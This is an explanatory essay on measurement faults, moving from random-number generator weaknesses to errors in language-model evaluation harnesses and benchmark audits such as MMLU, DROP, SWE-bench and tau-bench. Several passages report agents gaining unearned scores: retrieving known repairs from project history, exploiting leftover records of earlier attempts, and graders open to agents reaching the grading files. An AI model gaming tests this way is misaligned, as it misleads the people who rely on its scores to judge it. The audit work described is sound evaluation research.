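Most researchers now use whichever generator their software supplies. According to Antunes, the default is the Mersenne Twister (published in 1998) in Python and the machine-learning library PyTorch, Philox in TensorFlow, and PCG in the numerical library NumPy.

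The Mersenne Twister consistently fails two BigCrush tests. In *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, Antunes (2025) infers from its continued popularity that its weaknesses matter little in practice. Popularity is weak evidence, since RANDU was popular too. Antunes offers more convincing evidence from experiments that tested seven generators in four complete programs, running each combination 30 times. The Mersenne Twister performed as well as PCG and Philox in all four programs.

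The generator with RANDU's constants did badly in three of the programs. It shifted the height and timing of the peak in a simulated epidemic. In a Python program that learns to recognise handwritten digits, it reduced accuracy from about 97.4% to 94.42%. A program learning to balance a pole scored 9 points with it and at least 285 with the modern generators. Two better congruential generators scored about 72 on the pole task, although they matched the modern ones on the epidemic and the digits.

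A second digit program, written in C++, showed no significant difference between the seven generators. But its average accuracy ranged from 79% to 87% depending on the generator, and individual runs varied widely, so the comparison could easily have missed a loss of three percentage points.

Large-scale testing has created a different problem, because occasional failures are hard to interpret. Wartel and Hill (2026), in *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing*, ran BigCrush on more than 1,000 streams (sequences with different starting states) from each of six generators. Only about 70% of the runs passed every test, and they concluded that claims of BigCrush resistance were untrue.

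Most of these failures are probably due to chance. BigCrush calculates about 160 P-values and flags any below 0.001 or above 0.999, so a perfect source would have at least one flagged value in 27.4% of runs (1 − 0.998¹⁶⁰). Wartel and Hill also give this figure. When they counted only P-values more extreme than 10⁻¹⁵, none of the six generators failed.

Antunes's results for 896 streams per generator fit the same explanation. A perfect source would average 0.32 flagged values per stream, and the versions of PCG and Philox averaged between 0.32 and 0.38. PyTorch's Mersenne Twister averaged 2.39, which is close to two failures in every stream plus the flagged values expected by chance.

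L'Ecuyer and Simard recommend repeating a test after a suspicious result, because a real defect will normally show up again. Wartel and Hill instead advise people who run parallel programs to use only streams that passed the whole battery of tests, though most of the streams this would exclude have no real defect.

BigCrush tested each stream separately, so it would also miss faults that involve more than one stream. NumPy's *Upgrading PCG64 with PCG64DXSM* warns that PCG64, its version of PCG, has statistical weaknesses in massively parallel programs that "were not apparent at the first release". NumPy plans to change its default to a modified version and says most users will never notice the problem. The notice also lists unaffected uses, such as programs with a single generator, so NumPy's users, unlike readers of Intel's entry for RANDU, can check whether the weakness affects them.

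## 2021 to 2024: shared scoring software and its first known faults

The people who build a scoring harness write the prompt and the marking rule. They also decide how the harness runs the model, finds the answer in the reply, standardizes it and averages the marks. By 2023, users of shared harnesses were finding that some of these choices changed scores by more than the differences between rival models.

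### How each step affects the score

The prompt template is the standard wording around each question. For multiple-choice tests, one common template lists the options with letters and asks for a letter. Another, the cloze template, shows only the question, and the harness checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compared the two on a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50.1% with the cloze template and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored 38.0% with the cloze template but only 26.6% with letters, which is close to guessing. Its replies showed that it was failing to follow the lettered format.

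Many templates also include a few solved examples, and their order can affect accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the same five examples.

The harness limits the length of the model's reply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Verma varied this limit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. Even the 256-token limit, which sounds reasonable for such problems, cut off 59.2% of the replies.

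The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can also affect the score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared engines while keeping the models, prompts and settings the same. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference engine and 61.9% with another. Most differences were much smaller, and in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference. Readers often cannot tell which engine a paper used. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine, according to Verma's summary of the study. Simulation papers had often failed to name their random number generator too.

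Next, the harness has to find the answer in the reply. Verma saved one set of GSM8K replies and applied three extraction rules to it:

| Extraction rule | Score |
|---|---:|
| Last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Number after "####", the marker in GSM8K's own solutions | 87.87% |
| Number after a phrase such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, otherwise the last number | 54.59% |

The last rule did badly because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

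Normalisation then removes differences in form that should not matter, such as a dollar sign or the comma in 1,000. The harness has to normalise the model's answer and the reference answer in the same way, or it will mark a correct reply wrong.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two ways of scoring GSM8K. The strict score requires the model's answer to match the correct answer exactly, while the loose score requires only that one contain the other. The company used the loose score because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. This avoided penalising a competitor for its formatting, but such a simple rule could also accept 180 when the answer is 18.

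Even the average score can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a model gets 50% in a subject with 900 questions and 90% in a subject with 100. Averaging over all the questions gives 54%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%. MMLU's official method averages over questions, and Biderman and colleagues report that the choice of method changes MMLU results by several percentage points.

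### The shared harnesses and their users

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has developed the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* since about 2021. Its documentation lists more than 60 academic benchmarks and names NVIDIA, Cohere and Mosaic ML among dozens of organisations that use the harness internally. When researchers disagree about how to run a benchmark, the developers give priority to the usual practice of companies that train models. Biderman and colleagues explain that these companies are harder to influence than other evaluators, and that many do not let outsiders test their models.

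Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) maintains Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM). CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for using non-standard prompts for MMLU, which made their scores hard to compare. HELM uses simple, standard prompts, and CRFM publishes all of them with the models' answers. CRFM has since evaluated models as recent as GPT-5.1.

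The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. The software dates from May 2024. Each evaluation combines a dataset, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model and a "scorer" that marks the answer. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. One example in the documentation asks the model to end its reply with a line that begins "ANSWER:". If the scorer cannot find that line, it marks the reply incorrect and records "No answer", even if the reply contains the right answer.

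Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built its own evaluation framework and run tens of thousands of samples through it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it announced that it would switch to Inspect after a three-month trial. The UK AI Security Institute says that Apollo wanted features that "would take us months to build ourselves", and that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect. Some researchers use more than one harness. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek examination questions, used both Inspect and EleutherAI's harness.

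Other developers run private versions. Liquid AI scored its text models with an internal harness because it thought the answer-finding rules in open harnesses "may miss correct answers due to formatting variations", but it used a public toolkit for multilingual image tests.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) also used its own harness, and checked it by rescoring other developers' models. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published scores was about two points. Scores on two coding tests differed by about 13 points because the original scripts generated or processed the answers differently.

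OpenAI has published some evaluation code as simple-evals. Biderman and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies can separate such code from their internal systems, though this takes a lot of work.

Laboratories often use the same benchmark questions but different software to score the answers. Private scoring software can protect a laboratory from a fault in EleutherAI's code, but it may have faults of its own, and outsiders cannot inspect it to find them. Laboratories that report scores on the same benchmark may have computed them differently, just as programs that called RANDU did not always use IBM's arithmetic.

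### Three MMLU scores for the same model

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's harness. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. One user on Hugging Face's forum doubted that this mattered, arguing that every model got the same prompt, so the leaderboard would still show which models were better.

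In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face's staff traced the difference to the software. Meta had adapted code from the benchmark's creators at the University of California, Berkeley. The staff ran eight models through that code, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, with these results in percent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
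| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The user was wrong about the ranking. Falcon-40B came first with EleutherAI's harness, but LLaMA-65B scored about seven points higher than Falcon-40B with the other two implementations. LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower with EleutherAI's harness than with Berkeley's code, while the three weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu had found LLaMA ahead of Falcon in a separate evaluation.

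The prompts differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's version left out the line that named the subject. But the main cause was probably the marking, since each program had its own way of deciding which option the model had chosen:

- Berkeley's code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM took the token that the model was most likely to write next. If that was anything but the correct letter, the answer was wrong.
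- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of the option.

The three can disagree. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.20, B 0.10, C and D almost nothing, and an unrelated word 0.30. Berkeley's code marks this correct because A is more probable than the other letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written the unrelated word.

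EleutherAI's harness scores the text of each option as well as its letter. If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.20, and the text of option A a probability of 0.3 once the letter is given, the complete answer has a probability of 0.20 × 0.3, or 0.06. If the same figures for option B are 0.10 and 0.9, its complete answer has a probability of 0.09. The harness therefore takes B as the model's answer and marks it wrong.

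Hugging Face did not declare any of these methods the best. Comparing only the four answer letters may help weak models too much, because they might otherwise have written something else. The discrepancy was therefore less clearly a defect than RANDU's planes. The mistake was to treat scores from different methods as comparable because they were all labeled "MMLU".

Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then changed its method to match Berkeley's results, and Hugging Face began rescoring the whole leaderboard. Similar problems can still arise with newer models. In Verma's tests, Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on MMLU with three suitable set-ups, but 21.1% when the harness looked for the answer letter at the start of a chat reply, where the model did not reliably put it. A similar change of method changed Mistral-7B's score by only 1.6 points, so users cannot correct for it by adding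 a fixed number of points.

### The DROP reading test

DROP tests whether a model can read a passage and then count, sort or calculate to answer a question about it. Hugging Face added it to the leaderboard in autumn 2023, again using EleutherAI's harness. Most models scored below 10 out of 100.

Hugging Face's staff became suspicious when they plotted the DROP scores against each model's average on four older benchmarks. Models with higher averages should have done better on DROP, but only a few did. One user told Hugging Face that a model's DROP score changed from 0.206 to 0.146 when it processed eight questions at a time instead of two. Another user, binhtang, found a scoring fault in a single reply from Mistral 7B and described it in the forum thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023). The model had correctly answered 10 but then started writing a new passage, and the harness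 scored the whole text. Hugging Face replied on 30 November that it had been investigating for weeks and had found other problems.

Hugging Face's post *Open LLM Leaderboard* works through a similar case. The reference answer is 10. The model writes 10, leaves a blank line and continues with "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The harness processed this reply as follows:

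1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, but not at line breaks. The 10, the blank line and the word "Passage:" therefore stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon after "Passage".
3. It converted every piece that was a number to a standard decimal form. The reference answer became 10.0. The model's 10 did not change, because the piece that contained it also contained a word.
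4. It removed the line breaks, which finally made the model's 10 a separate word.
5. It compared the words in the reply with the reference answer. Since "10" and "10.0" are different strings of characters, it found no match, and the correct answer scored zero.

Fixing the number conversion would not have been enough. DROP's main measure, the F1 score, combines two shares: how much of the model's answer appears in the reference, and how much of the reference appears in the model's answer. Hugging Face lists seven different words in the processed reply. With one match among them, the shares are 1/7 and 1, which gives an F1 score of

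2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

Another fault caused the extra words. The harness ended each reply at the first full stop. Prompts for DROP contained solved examples, so a model that had picked up the pattern would give its answer and then begin the next passage, continuing until it wrote a full stop. The same rule cut decimals short, so 12.25 became 12.

A team from Zeno, which made tools for analysing model output, joined the investigation and examined the results of five models. None had a correct result on any question with a decimal answer. The team also found that good models that wrote long replies had lower scores. The error therefore affected all five models, but it lowered scores most for models that imitated the examples well.

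As a test, Hugging Face cut the saved replies at the first line break and scored them again. The DROP scores then agreed well with the other benchmarks. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had already taken eight years of GPU time (summed across many graphics processors), much of it for DROP.

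Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. EleutherAI's developers had followed the benchmark's official code very closely, so someone would have to write a new version of the scoring code. Comparing the harness with the official code would probably not have exposed the number fault, for the same reason that Wesleyan's comparison with IBM's sample results could not expose RANDU.

The leaderboard made the problem much easier to see, because it showed many models' scores side by side. A laboratory that tested only its own model would have seen one low score and might well have blamed the model. Hugging Face noticed the problem within weeks of adding DROP, although DROP had been in use for several years.

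### Changes to the harnesses since 2023

A similar stopping fault affected GSM8K, which Hugging Face had added in the same update as DROP. The harness cut off replies at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that wrote long explanations. Hugging Face disclosed this in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, which introduced the leaderboard's second version in 2024. The company has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

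EleutherAI rewrote much of its harness for version 0.4.0. Users can now change the prompt and the rule for extracting answers in a configuration file, and share that file. The harness also reports a standard error with each score by default and can save every reply for inspection. Since July 2025 it has been able to remove a model's reasoning before scoring, which keeps numbers in the reasoning from being mistaken for the answer.

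Some improvements make old and new scores harder to compare. In the notes for version 0.4.7 of its harness, EleutherAI warned that an earlier change to the spacing in chat prompts was incompatible with previous versions and particularly affected multiple-choice tests. EleutherAI gives a task a new version number when the task changes, so researchers can report which version they ran. Developers also continue to find ordinary bugs. Version 0.4.10 of the harness fixed an off-by-one error in the maximum length when used with the inference engine vLLM.

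vLLM sometimes gives different output from Hugging Face's engine, so EleutherAI provides a script that compares their results, with Hugging Face's engine as the reference. However, the reference can also be wrong. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test with vLLM and 0.070 with Hugging Face's engine, and it is the 0.070 that looks implausible.

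Inspect Evals' maintainers now ask users who find a fault to upload the log of a run that demonstrates it, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. The log includes the model's replies, the same kind of evidence that exposed the fault in DROP.

Zhao and colleagues studied 57 harnesses and classified 16,560 problems and requests that users reported. Most concerned missing features, poor documentation or inadequate checks on inputs and outputs. About 8%, or nearly 1,400, involved code that ran but gave incorrect results. Only 22.8% of the harnesses could estimate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% could alert users when a score dropped between runs.

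One of the reported errors was in a Hugging Face scoring library. A function for image tests should have divided the correctly marked area by the area marked by the model, the reference or both. It divided by the reference area alone, so a model that marked the whole image could get a perfect score. The function gave plausible numbers and no error message, and the fault was found only when a user compared its output with that of another implementation.

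## 2025 and 2026: audits of shared benchmarks

From 2025, auditors went beyond the scoring software to examine the benchmarks' tasks, reference answers and the tests that decide whether a model's work passes. In the broadest of these audits, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues checked its precision against expert reviews and faults others had reported.

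Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, such as repairing software or changing a flight booking. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main conditions. A task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability it tests, and a pass should mean that the agent has solved the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, of which seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

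### Wrong answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, according to Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. That July, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature, and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The benchmark's makers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

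The makers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which probably raised the error rate. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models answer 90% of the others correctly. The filter would keep 95 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the accepted questions would then have a wrong key.

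Wrong answer keys have little effect on the scores of models that fail most questions, but they lower scores more as models improve. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, reports that wrong keys limit the achievable score on the Arabic version of MMLU to about 96%. The model's developers had three leading AI models review suspect questions in 15 benchmark sets. For about half of the questions the developers removed, at least two of the three reviewers judged the reference answer wrong. Translated benchmarks were particularly prone to wrong keys because translation can change which answer is correct.

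Experts also make mistakes in small, carefully built benchmarks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. The answers are numerical wherever possible, so that the grader does not have to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly, or 98%. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the physicists' own solutions contained mistakes. With only 50 problems, each uncorrected error would have lowered the score by two percentage points.

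After the final runs, an automated analysis found two more problems whose wording left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues expanded the answer key to accept the conventions that agents had used in their runs. They warn anyone repeating the evaluation that a later model could still choose another valid convention and be marked wrong.

### Tests that accept wrong work

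τ-bench tests customer-service agents on airline and retail requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checks that the booking records have not changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%.

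An airline score of 50% could therefore come from an agent that understands the ticket rules, or from one that takes no action on the impossible requests and completes only 12% of the tasks by doing something useful. Running an agent that should score zero is a known-answer check that does not require an AI model.

Other graders on the list had similar weaknesses. KernelBench tests code written for graphics processors by running it on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout, so the tests could not catch code that failed on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, loose text matching and an unchecked model judge inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, did not fully block agents from the files used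 to grade them, so an agent could have scored 100% without completing any job.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader had counted signs of an attempt as proof of success, which raised scores by 32.5%. The figures for CVE-Bench and SWE-Lancer show how far a score could be wrong, but not every published score was necessarily wrong by that much.

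SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, also had tests that were too lenient. Its tasks come from resolved problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the unrepaired code, and must change the code without seeing the tests. The change is accepted if it makes the previously failing tests pass and does not break any others. Zhu and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues, who wrote additional tests and found that wrong repairs had been accepted on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version that experts had already screened.

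### Tests that reject right work

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which it released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, but progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks.

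For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Tests required details of the solution that the task did not mention | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for additional features that the task did not mention | 18.8% |
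| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task was to make a diagram tool recognise a certain kind of Python annotation. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer had chosen and that did not appear in the task's report, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Another task described only one of three related bugs, but its tests covered all three.

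OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents examined these in depth, a researcher judged 200 tasks broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

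Some of these faults can make scores too high rather than too low. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model that scores 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests or leaked solutions could explain those passes.

The replacement that Speed and Laurito recommended for RANDU in 1971 had the same kind of fault in five dimensions. SWE-Bench Pro likewise shared its predecessor's weakness, because its makers also took tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. Programmers write such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out.

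Graders can also reject correct work by requiring too much precision. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The grader penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others depended on chance and could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic corrected these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. Because the scaffold also changed, the rise does not measure the effect of the grading errors alone.

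A benchmark can also become unfair over time. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its browser tasks use live websites. According to Zhu and colleagues, site redesigns broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered the best open-source agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

### Leaked solutions

SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the original repair. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks.

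This experiment shows that solutions had leaked, but not how much the leaks raised scores. A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. These tasks account for 6.2 points of its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. It may have solved some of the other 30 by lucky guesses.

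Agents can also find a solution while they are working. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined records of successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. Cursor then blocked access to the projects' later history and restricted access to the internet:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
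|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the effect, because its own model, Composer, lost more points than the rival model. But restricting internet access also blocks legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, which may account for part of the drop. The 63% does not mean that Opus 4.8 needed the leak for all those tasks, because its score fell by much less.

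Leaks can also occur in a laboratory's own tests. Anthropic noticed that Claude had an unfair advantage in some internal tests because it could look at the history left by earlier attempts at the same task.

### Unequal running conditions

Terminal-Bench tests agents on technical work at a computer's command line, such as building software or training a model. Anthropic's scores on version 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of its runs failed because of faults in the computing set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced the difference in scores to how strictly each system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

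Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount reduced set-up failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, because most of the attempts that avoided a set-up failure would have failed anyway. Above that level, set-up failures fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points because agents were now solving tasks with methods that needed more memory. The score differed by six points between strict enforcement and no limit.

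A resource limit can favour one model over another. In a statistics task, some models first install a large set of standard software, which can use up the memory before they write any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences of less than three points unless the test conditions are known to match.

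Even the number of tasks can differ. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its computing set-up. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Chance produces differences of a similar size under identical conditions. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. Averaging more runs reduces this error, but not the error caused by a memory limit that is the same in every run.

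### Changes in ranking and changes in level

A test that rejects every correct solution lowers all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if some models remember from training the function name that the test requires, they score higher than equally capable models that don't. OpenAI found evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass that task's unfair tests.

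Lenient tests caused the clearest measured change in ranking. Yu and colleagues found wrong repairs on only 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. Small corrections can change rankings this much because neighbouring scores are so close. For example, the entries in places 14 to 17 of a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard reproduced by Snorkel AI are within half a point of each other.

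*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an audit of tasks that turn plain English into database queries, in which correcting questions and reference answers also changed the ranking of methods. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a similar result from Balepur and colleagues, who used a tool called BenchMarker on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random did. This is weaker evidence because the remaining questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty.

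METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Several of its tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this fault penalised models that followed the instruction and favoured models that ignored the stated target.

In other cases, researchers measured only a change in the level of scores. Cursor's restrictions lowered both models' scores without changing their order, although the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. In Anthropic's resource experiments, more memory helped every Claude model tested, but by different amounts. The OSWorld and CORE-Bench corrections each concern a single model or agent, so they do not show whether rankings changed. FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam established an error rate but did not compare models before and after correction.

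### What the audits could miss

An audit, like a statistical test, can detect only certain kinds of faults. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, so its audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but not those that accept wrong work. The developers of Jais 3 acknowledge a similar gap, since their method ignored any question that all the selected models answered correctly. Yu and colleagues could find lenient tests by adding new tests, but that method does not help with tests that are too strict.

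Auditing software can also have bugs. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a tool meant to reword questions and check whether models still answered them correctly. On question-and-answer benchmarks, one of its rules left between 57% and 93% of the questions unchanged. A model would look robust to rewording because it had answered the same question twice.

Repairs can also introduce new flaws. When Balepur and colleagues had language models rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but BenchMarker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

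Even so, checking a benchmark has become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models audited 50 complex tasks for less than $15. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the same method found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. Some made tasks impossible to solve. Experts still had to review the findings because the models' confidence and severity ratings were unreliable.

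### Time to detection and correction

The dates below are those of publication, and some users probably noticed the faults earlier.

| Benchmark and fault | Released | Fault published | Found by | Old scores corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: credit for doing nothing | June 2024 | July 2025 | Zhu and colleagues | No general correction known |
| SWE-bench Verified: lenient tests | August 2024 | By July 2025 | Yu and colleagues | Recalculated in their audit |
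| SWE-bench Verified: strict tests and leaks | August 2024 | February 2026 | OpenAI | No; OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| CORE-Bench: strict grading | September 2024 | 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: wrong keys | January 2025 | July 2025 | FutureHouse | No general correction known |
| SWE-Bench Pro: broken tasks | September 2025 | July 2026 | OpenAI | No; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
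| Terminal-Bench 2.0: unequal resources | November 2025 | February 2026 | Anthropic | No; later versions changed the limits |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: faulty tasks | November 2025 | May 2026 | Users and developers | Partly; 14 combinations compared on both versions |
| TheoPhysEval: wrong keys | October 2026 | October 2026 | Its makers | Yes, before publication |

Most of these faults became public between three and eighteen months after release. Learmonth and Lewis published RANDU's failure on triples in 1973, at least six years after IBM released the generator.

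Benchmark errors have been corrected less consistently than they have been found. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has continued to report 2026 models' scores on the May 2025 revision, which predates FutureHouse's check. This keeps new scores comparable with older ones, but the same errors affect both.

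SWE-Bench Pro had also spread beyond OpenAI by the time of the audit. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for a public dashboard, as it explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But Artificial Analysis had dropped it before OpenAI's retraction because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed". Readers therefore see a warning along with the scores, whereas RANDU's users rarely saw one.

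Terminal-Bench's developers have done the most to organise corrections. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Z.AI, a Chinese AI company, contributed to 11 of the repairs. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight had resource limits that were too tight for at least one valid method. Most of the agent and model combinations the developers compared scored higher on the new version, by up to 12.1 points, so scores from the two versions should not appear in the same ranking.

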